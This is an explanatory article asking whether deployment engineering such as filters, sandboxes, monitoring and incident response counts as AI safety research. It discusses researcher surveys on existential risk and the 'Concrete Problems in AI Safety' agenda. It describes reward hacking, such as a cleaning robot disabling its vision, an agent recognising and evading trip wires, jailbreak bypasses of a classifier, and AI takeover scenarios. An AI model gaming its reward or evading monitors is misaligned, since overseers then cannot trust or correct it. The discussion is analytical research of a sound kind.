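# What counts as AI safety research, and whether deployment engineering belongs to it

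## The activities in dispute and the ways of drawing the line

AI safety is the field that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Its technical side covers the systems themselves and the software and hardware around them, but not law or policy. A new method of training a language model to refuse dangerous requests clearly counts as AI safety research. Researchers disagree about the work that begins when a company deploys a model, such as deciding who gets access, filtering requests and answers, watching for misuse and repairing what fails. Some call this work safety research, while others call it engineering that happens to matter for safety. One respondent to a 2021 survey of researchers who study AI risk excluded it from the term "AI safety".

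### One model from research to correction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 national governments, divides the life of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers collect and clean data, pre-train a model to learn patterns from billions or trillions of examples, post-train it towards particular behaviour, combine it with other software, release it, and then monitor and update it. In practice the stages overlap. Safety work divides more naturally into research, training, evaluation, release, operation and correction. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates all of these except correction.

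Research comes first, because someone has to invent a safety technique and find out whether it works. In its safety overview of Astra, for example, OpenAI credits new training techniques with making the model much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.) Devising those techniques was research, and developers apply such techniques to the model during the training stage. In a post before the launch, OpenAI reported that it had trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably.

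Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's behaviour and goals match what its designers or users intend. OpenAI put Astra through an alignment evaluation that could block the company's own staff from using the model. Six days after publishing the test results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a caveat that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

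The next activity is release. Staged release means giving access in steps and studying the effects between them. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI would give Astra first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying subscribers and outside developers within days. It limited the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers. Steps only days apart leave little time to study the effects.

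OpenAI monitors Astra's full trajectories while the model operates inside the company. A trajectory is the complete record of what the model does during a task, including its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. OpenAI has also described monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity. Monitoring in this sense means watching a system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states while it is in use, to detect harm and intervene. Some people use the word more loosely. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) apply it to any measurement of a system in operation, whether or not anybody is ready to intervene.

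Correction is easier to see in a different model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. According to *Grounded*, a newsletter account of the episode, the US Commerce Department was worried about a jailbreak and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals three days after the launch. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Lacsina reported in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that the model was largely the same when it returned. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a program that sorts requests, around the model. It catches prompts aimed at finding software vulnerabilities or writing code to exploit them, and passes them to an older model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding requests by mistake.

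### What deployment engineering consists of

The repair of Fable 5 mostly changed what surrounded the model, not the model itself. That is typical of deployment engineering, which means building and running whatever surrounds a model in use. Deployment engineers work mostly on the system rather than the model. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

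Deployment engineering includes access rules, which settle who may use which functions, and filters, which block harmful requests or answers. Engineers also confine AI agents (systems that plan and act through software tools) to a closed environment, or sandbox, where their mistakes cannot spread. They keep logs that investigators can read afterwards, update the system when somebody finds a fault, and follow an incident response routine in the hours after something goes wrong. All of these measures have drawbacks and can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but they take extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Confining an agent to a sandbox limits both the damage it can do and the tasks it can finish.

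Deployment can also begin inside the company, with a developer's own staff using a system weeks or months before any customer sees it. OpenAI isolated and monitored Astra during its internal development and use, so a good deal of deployment engineering was in place before the public release.

### Four ways of drawing the line

The most permissive way to draw the line is by the aim of the work. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition explicitly includes deployment, and it also covers harms such as bias and loss of privacy, which many safety researchers treat as outside their field.

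Defining AI safety by the severity of the harm gives a much smaller field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were concerned with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. On this view, a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen may count as safety work, but one that blocks insults does not, even if the same engineers build both with the same tools. However, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, found research on a wide range of risks across the whole life of AI systems, and therefore argues against associating the field mainly with existential risk.

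Others draw the line by method, treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, a view Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe as increasingly popular. One tradition within that discipline, system safety, treats safety as a property of a whole system in its context of use, including people and organisations. On that view, it would be odd to exclude deployment. A related proposal separates safety from security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and centres it on settings without an attacker. By that definition, the new classifier around Fable 5, built to stop people who want help with hacking, would be security work.

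The last way to draw the line is by the stage at which people do the work, and it bears most directly on deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts research topics into risk assessment, development (methods that developers apply before deployment), control (tools for use after deployment) and societal resilience (preparing society for failures and misuse). It counts all four as technical AI safety research and excludes only policy research. Someone else could use the same categories but count only the first two.

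Stopping there requires knowing where the system ends, which isn't obvious. The previous year's edition, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), gives the example of an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. Engineers do the same work to build the filter either way, but it counts as design if the filter is part of the system and as control added from outside if the system is only the language model. The figure caption that gives the example muddles its area numbers, but this is the only reading that fits the overlap it is meant to explain.

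The dispute ranges between a narrow and a broad definition of AI safety research. The narrow definition counts only research done before, and separately from, building and running the system it is meant to make safe. For Astra, this includes inventing the new training techniques, if that was done separately from the product, and very little else. It excludes even training Astra to refuse hacking requests, because that training was part of building Astra. The broad definition also counts technical work on releasing a system and on monitoring, containing and correcting it in use.

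### Whether work serves safety, and whether it is research

The narrow definition excludes deployment work both for its timing and for not being research, and people who argue over the definition often shift from one ground to the other. It helps to ask separately whether work serves safety and whether it is research. Installing a well-known filter serves safety without being research, while finding a cheaper way to train a more capable model is research that may not improve safety. The distinction matters in practice because Casper and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if someone had applied them.

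Government statisticians have had to define research because they count how much countries spend on it. They use the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The manual defines research and experimental development (R&D) as creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it. An activity must meet all five of the manual's criteria to qualify. For example, investigating new ways of measuring temperature counts as R&D, but keeping daily temperature records does not, because it is a standard procedure.

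The same test works on AI monitoring. A team trying to build a better detector of deception from a model's internal computations is clearly doing research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such detectors among the known safeguards but adds that current ones lack robustness and reliability, so the team still has something to discover. Staff who keep an existing content filter running by installing updates, checking the logs and restarting whatever has crashed are doing routine engineering.

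| Criterion | What it requires | Building a better deception detector | Keeping an existing filter running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Findings that are new, and in a company new to the industry | Yes: no reliable method exists yet | No: the filter and its upkeep are standard |
| Creative | Original ideas, beyond routine changes | Yes: the team needs a hypothesis about which internal patterns go with deception | No: staff follow a procedure |
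| Uncertain in outcome | Doubt at the start about the result, the cost or the time | Yes: the signal may be absent, or may vanish in the next model | Hardly: staff know what a working filter looks like |
| Systematic | A plan, a budget and records | Yes | Yes, in a well-run company |
| Transferable or reproducible | Results that others could use or repeat | Yes, once the team writes up the method | The instructions transfer, but they hold no new knowledge |

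The filter staff may meet the fourth criterion better than many researchers do, but they still fail the test because their work, however diligent, is not novel. The manual makes the same distinction for software. New security techniques count as R&D, while standard security checks and routine maintenance and debugging of existing systems do not.

None of the five criteria concerns when the work is done. Developing the deception detector is research even though the detector is meant for monitoring a model in use. The OECD uses the term "feedback" R&D for new research needed to solve a technical problem that appears after a product has gone into production. Drug trials that continue after a medicine is on the market also count if they bring a further scientific or technological advance. Routine tests, however, are not R&D even when research staff carry them out, so running a standard set of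 test questions on a new model before its release would not qualify. Anyone who excludes deployment work because it is not research would therefore have to exclude much of pre-release testing too, and would have to include deployment work that leads to new discoveries.

Monitoring falls on both sides of this line. Software companies monitored their running systems long before modern AI, and Rao and colleagues trace the practice to methods of software operation that were taking shape by 2008. They also report that validated ways of monitoring deployed AI systems are only beginning to appear. So running a monitor is mostly engineering, while finding out which monitors work is still largely research. The Fable 5 classifier was routine work if Anthropic's engineers assembled it from known parts, but R&D if they had to find out whether any classifier could stop the bypass without seriously impairing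 ordinary coding.

The *Frascati Manual*, which is used to measure R&D, defines it broadly. Development, the "D", covers systematic work towards new or improved products, as long as that work also produces new knowledge. A researcher who reserves the word "research" for more fundamental inquiry will count fewer activities as research.

### Why the line matters

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field shape what its members read, whom they work with, and whom politicians and journalists consult as experts. The boundaries also affect funding and staff counts. A foundation with a budget for technical safety research must decide whether a better sandbox qualifies, and a company that reports the size of its safety staff must decide whether to count the people who run its filters.

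Forecasts also depend on where the line is drawn. In an invented example, two people put the risk of a catastrophe at 20%. Both believe that much more research of the narrow kind would lower it to 15%, and that adding much more deployment work would lower it further, to 8%. If they are asked how far the risk would fall with much more "technical AI safety research", the one who uses the narrow definition answers 5 percentage points and the one who includes deployment work answers 12, although they disagree only about what the phrase means.

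## The 2021 survey: how the definition changed the answers

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed people who work on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical AI safety research. He also asked how likely the same outcome was because of AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. Most respondents gave the second cause a higher probability. Some explained the difference in comments, and a few said they had not counted deployment, or building the system, as "research".

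### Whom Bensinger asked, and what

Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed the survey on at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He estimated that about 117 people received it. This figure is rough because CHAI's representative counted from memory, and at OpenAI the survey went into a chat channel of 85 people with a request that only those who fitted the description answer. When the survey closed on 26 May, 44 people had replied, about 38% of the estimated recipients. Only 27 named an employer, and none named DeepMind.

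Bensinger asked for two probabilities. The first, called the *research estimate* here, is the probability that the future will turn out drastically less valuable than it might have been "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The second, the *misalignment estimate*, is the probability of the same loss as a result of AI systems not doing, or not optimising, what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Bensinger had meant to ask only the first question and added the second when Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, proposed it. The second question made it possible to see how much the answers depended on the word "research".

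He published the questions and his notes on them before the results, in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, so that readers could guess the outcome. In the notes he defined technical AI safety research as good-quality technical research into how to get highly capable AI systems to produce reliably beneficial outcomes in the long term. This definition specifies the aim of the research, but not when people do it or whether they also build the system.

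Another note narrowed the definition. Bensinger wanted respondents to compare the actual future with that of a world as similar as possible in which humanity had put a huge effort into technical AI safety. As an example, he suggested imagining that ten thousand top researchers had their brains copied into software and worked together on the problem for what felt to them like 200 years, "well before the advent of AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Respondents who took the example literally would arrive at something close to the narrow definition, while those who relied on the general definition could include much more.

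Bensinger expected the two estimates to differ. In a third note, he explained that someone might give a lower research estimate if they thought misaligned AI would remain a serious danger even after such an effort. That difference would come from their view of how hard the problem is. He did not mention in the notes that the estimates could also differ because of which activities respondents counted as research.

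### The answers

The mean estimate was about 30% for the research question and about 40% for the misalignment question. The medians were 20% and 30%. One respondent gave only ranges, 10–50% and 10–90%, and Bensinger left that reply off his chart.

The other 43 people gave one number for each question. In the published spreadsheet, 29 of them gave a higher estimate for the misalignment question than for the research question, nine gave equal estimates and five gave a lower one. If people who gave unequal answers had been equally likely to put either number higher, a split at least as lopsided as 29 to 5 would occur about once in 26,000 tries. The tendency to give a higher misalignment estimate is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although Bensinger's note about why the answers might differ may have encouraged it.

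The difference between the two questions was small for a typical respondent but very large for a few. It was five percentage points or less in 12 of the 29 pairs. Across all 43, the median was five points and the average was ten. Five people with differences of 30 points or more account for half of the net total, so it helps to know what they had in mind.

### What respondents took research to include

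One of the five, who worked at Open Philanthropy on strategy or governance, answered 20% and 50%. The respondent wrote that deployment-related work was really important and that they had taken technical research to exclude it, "hence the large gap". This is the survey's clearest case of the definition affecting an answer. The respondent did not say how much the research estimate would rise if deployment work counted, and admitted to having thought little about the numbers.

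A technical researcher at OpenAI, who answered 15% and 30%, was more explicit. The research estimate depended on whether "technical AI safety research" meant only work done before AGI and separately from building it. The researcher described two ways of using the ten thousand people. They could spend the 200 years building the first AGI themselves, thinking carefully about how to make it safe, or they could do research for 200 years and then hand a blueprint to the people building AGI, who might not follow it. The researcher answered for the second case, and wrote that the research estimate would otherwise have been basically the same as the misalignment estimate.

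Several respondents raised the possibility that the people who build AGI might not follow the safety research. A technical researcher from CHAI or Berkeley answered 68% on the research question and 63% on the misalignment question, one of the five pairs in which the research number was higher. This person found it ambiguous whether the research question covered failures to apply research, and decided that it did. A catastrophe would therefore count even if some people had done enough research but others had not known about it, not cared or applied it badly. But a strategy researcher at FHI, who answered 10% and 12%, used the same possibility to explain why their misalignment estimate was the higher one.

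So two people had the same failure in mind but put it on opposite sides of the boundary. The FHI researcher's gap was also only two points, while the OpenAI researcher's was fifteen. The boundary matters a great deal only to someone who doesn't expect builders to use good research when they have it.

A technical researcher at MIRI answered 26% and 66% and gave three possible reasons for the gap. Researchers might solve alignment, but whoever builds the system might apply the solution poorly or not at all. Alignment might always make systems somewhat less capable, so that competition leads to disaster anyway. Or perhaps nobody can solve alignment. Only the first reason concerns where research ends, and the respondent did not say how much of the 40-point gap each reason explained.

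The respondent with the widest gap answered 20% and 90%. This person thought that technical safety research was necessary but not sufficient, and that humanity needs a major effort on a much broader set of things. The respondent did not list the other things. They might include deployment work, but they might also include treaties or better company management, which even the broad definition leaves out because they are not technical.

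### The logic of attributed risk

Some notation helps to show why the research estimate moves with the definition. Let C be the event that an existential catastrophe happens. Let S be a set of activities, for example all research done before and apart from building AGI. The research question then asks for the probability that a catastrophe happens *and* that a massive effort in S would have prevented it:

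A(S) = P(C happens, and a massive effort in S would have prevented it)

A(S) is the risk that a person attributes to the lack of S. It cannot exceed P(C), the total probability of catastrophe. The rest of P(C) is the risk of catastrophes that would happen even with S.

Now let T be a larger set that contains everything in S and also, say, monitoring and incident response. Moving from S to T changes the attributed risk by

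A(T) − A(S) = P(C happens, and T would have prevented it but S would not) − P(C happens, and S would have prevented it but T would not)

The last term covers cases in which the added work backfires. For instance, good monitoring might make a company confident enough to release a dangerous system that it would otherwise have kept switched off. If the added work never backfires, the term is zero and A(T) is at least as large as A(S), so a broader definition of research cannot lower the research estimate.

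P(C) stays the same because it is a forecast about the actual world, given whatever effort humanity makes. Classifying monitoring as research does not change the risk in that world.

The OpenAI researcher's reply can serve as a worked example. Call the blueprint version S and the version in which the researchers also build the system T. The misalignment estimate was 30% under either reading. From the comment,

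A(S) = 15%

A(T) ≈ 30%

A(T) − A(S) ≈ 15 percentage points

The same person, with the same beliefs about AI, could therefore have reported the risk from too little technical AI safety research as either 15% or about 30%, depending on whether building the system counts as research. A reader who saw only the 15% might conclude that this researcher expected even a gigantic research effort to leave half the danger in place. That conclusion is correct only if research stops once the system is designed.

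However, the 15 points do not measure the effect of deployment engineering. The larger figure is for a scenario in which careful researchers spend 200 years building the first AGI. This scenario adds technical work, but it also changes who is in charge and removes the pressure to hurry. Ten thousand people who spent the same time on better filters and sandboxes for someone else's AGI might achieve much less. The reply shows that changing the definition can double an answer, but not how much of the increase would come from the disputed deployment work.

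The misalignment estimate fits into the same scheme. Let M be the event that a catastrophe happens because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended. Then

P(M) − A(S) = P(M happens, and S would not have prevented it) − P(a catastrophe of another kind happens, and S would have prevented it)

The 29 people who gave misalignment the higher estimate put more weight on misaligned systems that research could not stop. The five who gave the research question the higher estimate put more weight on other harms that research could prevent. One of them, who answered 73% for research and 70% for misalignment, mentioned other AI risks that have technical solutions. Another, who answered 10% and 5%, thought a massive research effort might fix failures of human coordination, and listed nuclear war and climate change among the disasters it might avert. This person read the research question more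 broadly than anyone else in the survey, but did not include any deployment work in it.

A(S) is also a poor measure of how important an activity is. If a catastrophe could be avoided only by doing both more alignment research and more deployment work, more of either alone would not prevent it, so A(S) would be zero for each and the whole risk for the two together. If either were enough, A(S) would be the whole risk for each, and the two figures would add up to twice the total. The answer of 20% and 90% looks like the first case. Someone who considers research necessary but not sufficient can still give a low research estimate.

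The phrase "as a result of" can also change an answer. A commenter on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* put the total existential risk from AI at roughly 7% under two different readings of the research question. The commenter first took the question to be about futures in which too little research was the *key reason* for the loss, and answered 2.5%. After reading the note about the 200-year effort, the commenter raised the answer to 4%, because under the note a catastrophe counts if more research would have prevented it, even if its main cause was something else.

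### Other reasons for the gap

The comments do not support attributing the whole ten-point difference between the means to the boundary around research. Only five of the 44 respondents mentioned deployment, construction or the application of research. Four of these gave the higher estimate to misalignment, with gaps of 2, 15, 30 and 40 points, and together they account for about a fifth of the net difference. Even that is a generous estimate of the boundary's effect, because the 40-point gap came from the MIRI researcher who also blamed competition and the chance that alignment is impossible. But many respondents left no explanation, and some of them may have drawn the same boundary.

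Other respondents had quite different things in mind. One answered 15% and 50%, and the 50% included the possibility that human preferences are too incoherent for any AI to satisfy. In that case, an AI could only change people's preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfy those, and neither more deployment work nor more research would help.

A strategy researcher at FHI answered 10% and 50% but suspected that much of the 50% came from reading the question literally. A nearly ideal future may require advanced AI that does what people want. If nobody ever develops such AI, the future falls short, and in a literal sense AI systems have failed to do what people wanted, although nothing has gone wrong with their goals. On the most plausible narrow reading, this respondent would have answered about 15%, reducing the gap between the two answers from 40 points to about 5.

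The word "intended" also caused confusion. Another FHI researcher answered 48% to the research question and 56% to the misalignment question, which they took to be about AI systems that do things bad for the future as a whole. But the wording refers to what deployers want, and deployers may want bad things, in which case a disobedient system could be better for the world. The researcher would have answered 38% to the literal question. Their research estimate would then have been the higher of the two, moving their pair of answers from the group of 29 to the group of five.

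Respondents also differed about the size and side effects of the imagined effort. One MIRI researcher, who answered 50% and 70%, had pictured alignment research going much better, rather than an ideal effort by the whole of civilisation. A technical researcher who answered 25% and 30% reasoned that a civilisation that stopped to do 200 years of research first would have to be very willing to give up speed and competitive advantage, and that this willingness would itself remove most of the risk. Bensinger had stipulated that nothing else about the world should change, but this respondent did not think the research could be separated from that willingness.

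The commenter who put the total risk at 7% raised a related difficulty with the word "technical". They argued that ten thousand researchers with 200 years would drift into moral philosophy, political science and AI governance, because the researchers would notice fairly early that the biggest remaining problems were not technical. If told to stick to technical work, the researchers would find ways to do this other work and make it look technical. One respondent made the point more mildly, saying that the research estimate of 60% might go up if "technical" could include philosophy and social science. So the boundary of the set S was unclear for these fields as well as for deployment, the case some respondents noticed.

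### How much weight the numbers can bear

Bensinger, who ran the survey, rightly recommended caution about the results. Fewer than four in ten recipients answered, and recipients' views may have affected whether they responded. Some had followed an online discussion in which he argued for high estimates. Others who knew his opinion may have wanted to please him.

The levels certainly depend on who answered. MIRI staff were about 15% of the people who received the survey and 19% of those who named an employer, and their estimates were far above everyone else's. The gap between the two questions hardly depends on this at all:

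| Stated affiliation | People | Mean research estimate | Mean misalignment estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 10 |
| Another organisation | 22 | 19% | 28% | 9 |
| None given | 16 | 33% | 45% | 11 |

The groups are small, and a few large gaps drive the average in each. Still, if too many pessimists replied, that is a stronger reason to distrust the 30% and the 40% than the difference between them.

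Individual answers were unstable too. The person who answered 68% and 63% gave figures to the nearest three points, but added that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily move them by tens of points, so the five-point difference between the two is almost meaningless. The person's comment about applying research is better evidence because it shows how they understood the question.

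Small choices of wording also had large effects on the summary figures. In 2017, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability of *more than* 10% to a claim much like the one in the research question. When he checked this against the survey, counting both technical and strategy researchers, only 11 of 19 (58%) had done so, but another five had answered exactly 10%. If he had written "at least 10%", the figure would have been 84% and his guess would have been correct.

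### A survey that counted deployment from the start

In August 2020, a few months before Bensinger's survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a broader question to a similar group of 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defines an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided if its "development, deployment or governance of AI" had been different. Respondents didn't have to decide whether deployment belongs to research, because a catastrophic mistake at any stage would count.

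The mean answer was 23% and the median 10%. According to the blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, individual estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%.

Almost any catastrophe that more safety research would have prevented, or that disobedient systems caused, is also one that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. A consistent person should therefore give this broader question at least as high a probability as either of Bensinger's. But both the mean and the median were lower than his, even for the research question alone. No definition of research can explain that, so the cause must be who answered or how they read the questions.

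People from MIRI made up a larger share of Bensinger's respondents, which explains part of the difference between the two surveys. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the earlier survey worked at MIRI. This can't explain the whole difference, because Bensinger's respondents who named another organisation still had a median misalignment estimate of 26%.

The answer format may have contributed to the difference between the two surveys. Bensinger let people write any number, while Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list that began at 0.0001%. It had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger's wording, "drastically less than it could have been", may also sound like a more likely fate than "existential catastrophe", though the surveys meant roughly the same thing by these phrases. Answers differ at least as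 much between the two surveys as between the two questions within Bensinger's, so comparing answers from the same person is a safer way to see the effect of a definition than comparing averages from different surveys.

The broad definition also had unclear boundaries. A commenter on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that it would cover a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI could have prevented had one been built in time. One of the survey's organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear in the instructions. Another commenter objected to adding together the risk of too much AI and the risk of too little, because someone who learns that the total is 10% cannot tell whether to shut down AI research or increase its funding. The organiser accepted this and said they had wanted to learn what might go wrong rather than what to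 do about it.

The researchers also asked respondents to assume that AI had caused a catastrophe and to divide the blame among scenarios. Three of these involved misaligned systems. In one, a single hostile AI takes over the world. In another, many AI systems accidentally trained to seek influence eventually fail together. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. The other named scenarios were a war made worse by AI and the deliberate misuse of AI. The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three kinds of misalignment, leaving about half for war, misuse and everything else.

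How much a broader definition of research could add depends on the scenario. Many of the technical measures against misuse are deployment work, such as access rules, filters and monitoring. Research that ends with a blueprint for a well-aligned AI does little to stop a user from getting its help with a weapon, unless the blueprint also covers whom the AI should refuse. Someone who takes misuse seriously should therefore see a larger difference between the narrow and broad definitions than someone who worries only about a hostile superintelligence. For war, technical work of either kind probably matters less than diplomacy. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports a slight tendency for policy people to worry more about war and misuse and for technical people to worry more about hard optimisation problems. A respondent's profession could therefore influence the research estimate through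 both the scenarios that come to mind and the work that seems to count as research.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked another question that comes close to attributing risk to missing work, but it removed work instead of adding it. They asked respondents to imagine that people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality put no further money or effort into AI safety and governance. These are overlapping movements, concerned respectively with the long-term future, doing the most good and clear reasoning. Under that assumption, the mean probability of catastrophe rose from 23% to 32% and the median from 10% to 25%. Because the question combined safety and governance, respondents did not need to separate deployment engineering from research, and the increase does not show how much of the benefit they expected from technical work of any kind.

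It also measures something different from Bensinger's research question. How much risk would return if one group of people stopped their work is weak evidence of how much would disappear with an effort hundreds of times larger. Someone could think the present work achieves almost nothing because it is so small, but that a huge programme would remove most of the danger.

### The 2026 survey of safety leaders

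A more recent figure comes from a February 2026 survey of people who later attended that year's Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. The organisers ran the survey, and 59 people agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

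The questions behind this median and the 20% and 30% from 2021 are too different to show that the field's opinion has barely moved. Bensinger set no time limit, so a catastrophe in 2150 would count in his survey but not in the 2026 one. Disempowerment is also not quite the same as losing the value of the future. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which the attendee said need not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The choice of guests and the choice to publish may also have selected for particular views.

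The question's wording does not restrict the risk to AI, so an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war that ended humanity would count. One attendee put most of the probability on indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The question also does not attribute the risk to missing research, and the organisers did not ask which catastrophes more work would have prevented. In the notation used above, the survey gives a total probability, and A(S) could be anywhere between zero and that total, whatever S contains. An attendee who answered 25% could believe that more research of the narrow kind would remove twenty of those percentage points, or only two.

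Only 15% of the attendees put technical AI safety research among their top three choices for more resources. This isn't evidence that they attributed little of the risk to a lack of research, because they were choosing where extra money and people would help most. Someone can think research is vital but already better supplied than advocacy or policy.

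## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety": a research agenda about design, and its revision

In June 2016, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of five safety problems that they considered ready for experiments. The paper treats AI safety as the prevention of accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Most of its proposed remedies change how a system learns, although a few act while the system is running. Later researchers put more emphasis on monitoring, and some objected that the list overlooked what goes wrong once people use a system.

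### Safety engineering before 2016

Much of the earlier writing on AI safety concerned machines far more capable than any in existence. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, published online in 2012 and in *Topoi* in 2013) called for a new field of "AI Safety Engineering" for systems at roughly human level and above. Despite its name, the field would have had little to do with running a system. Yampolskiy and Fox argued that a machine smarter than people could get around any rule people imposed on it, so it would need safe and stable goals from the start, ideally with a mathematical proof that the goals would survive thousands of rounds of self-improvement. In an interview with MIRI, Yampolskiy said his approach differed from machine ethics mainly in the design of the system.

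The closest thing to deployment engineering in the article is confinement. One protocol would allow people to ask a confined AI only "safe questions", which have a fixed set of answers that people can check for themselves. A scientist with two possible cancer cures, each taking three years to test, could ask which to try first. Bad advice would delay the cure by three years but do no other harm. Yampolskiy and Fox thought such measures useful only as a stopgap until superhuman AI arrived, because a superintelligent machine might outwit its guards.

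Many AI researchers were impatient with such distant concerns. Conn (2016), introducing an interview with Amodei, recalled that researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI had often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most previous discussion had been hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. An agenda about design suited that purpose because machine learning researchers' work is designing and training models.

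### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues illustrate all five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. It uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The designer may have chosen the wrong reward, be unable to check the right one often enough, or have trained the robot badly.

Negative side effects come from a reward that leaves something out. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list everything. A more general remedy is to penalise change itself. In its simplest form, the robot would maximise

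(reward for the task) − λ · d(sₜ, s₀)

where d measures how much the present state of the room, sₜ, differs from its starting state, s₀, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This version fails because the robot would also resist changes that other people make. A better one compares the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is already carrying a heavy box. Another proposal discourages the robot from getting into positions where it could easily do damage, such as taking a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. All these remedies belong to training.

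Reward hacking means collecting the reward without doing the job. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can disable its own vision. Most of the proposed remedies, such as combining several rewards, capping the total or penalising plans to tamper with the reward, again belong to training. But engineers can also use a sandbox to isolate the running robot from its reward signal, or set trip wires. A trip wire is a weakness left in on purpose, which the robot could exploit but shouldn't. If the robot exploits it, monitoring software alerts the engineers and stops the robot at once. Amodei and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm.

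Scalable oversight here mostly concerns feedback during training, rather than supervision of a system in use. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but asking the owners every time would take too long. The main remedy is to let the robot see its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and have it learn which easier-to-obtain signals predict that reward. For instance, it might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" is a good predictor of the result of a long inspection. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggest simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. The agent would receive its reward on a random 10% of attempts, and researchers would test whether it learned nearly as fast as it would with a reward every time.

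Training and operation overlap in safe exploration. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Developers can let it learn in simulation or from human demonstrations. If it has to learn in the real world, they can restrict it to situations where any mistake is recoverable, program an emergency override or ask a person to approve risky actions. A robot that keeps learning in a customer's office is in training and in use at the same time, so research before deployment has no clear end.

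The last problem, distributional shift, arises when conditions differ from those in training. A robot trained in a factory may use harsh chemicals in an office or try to wash a pet with soap. If the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, developers can weight each training example by how often its input occurs in use divided by how often it occurs in training. If pets appear in 1% of training scenes and 20% of office scenes, each training scene with a pet counts 20 times. However, this does not help if the training data contain no pets, and nobody can test the assumption that the right answers stay the same. The robot must therefore also detect when its training does not apply, and then ask a person, gather more information or do something cautious. These responses are part of operation, although developers have to build them in advance. According to Amodei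 and colleagues, the question of how a reinforcement learning agent should respond was mostly unexplored.

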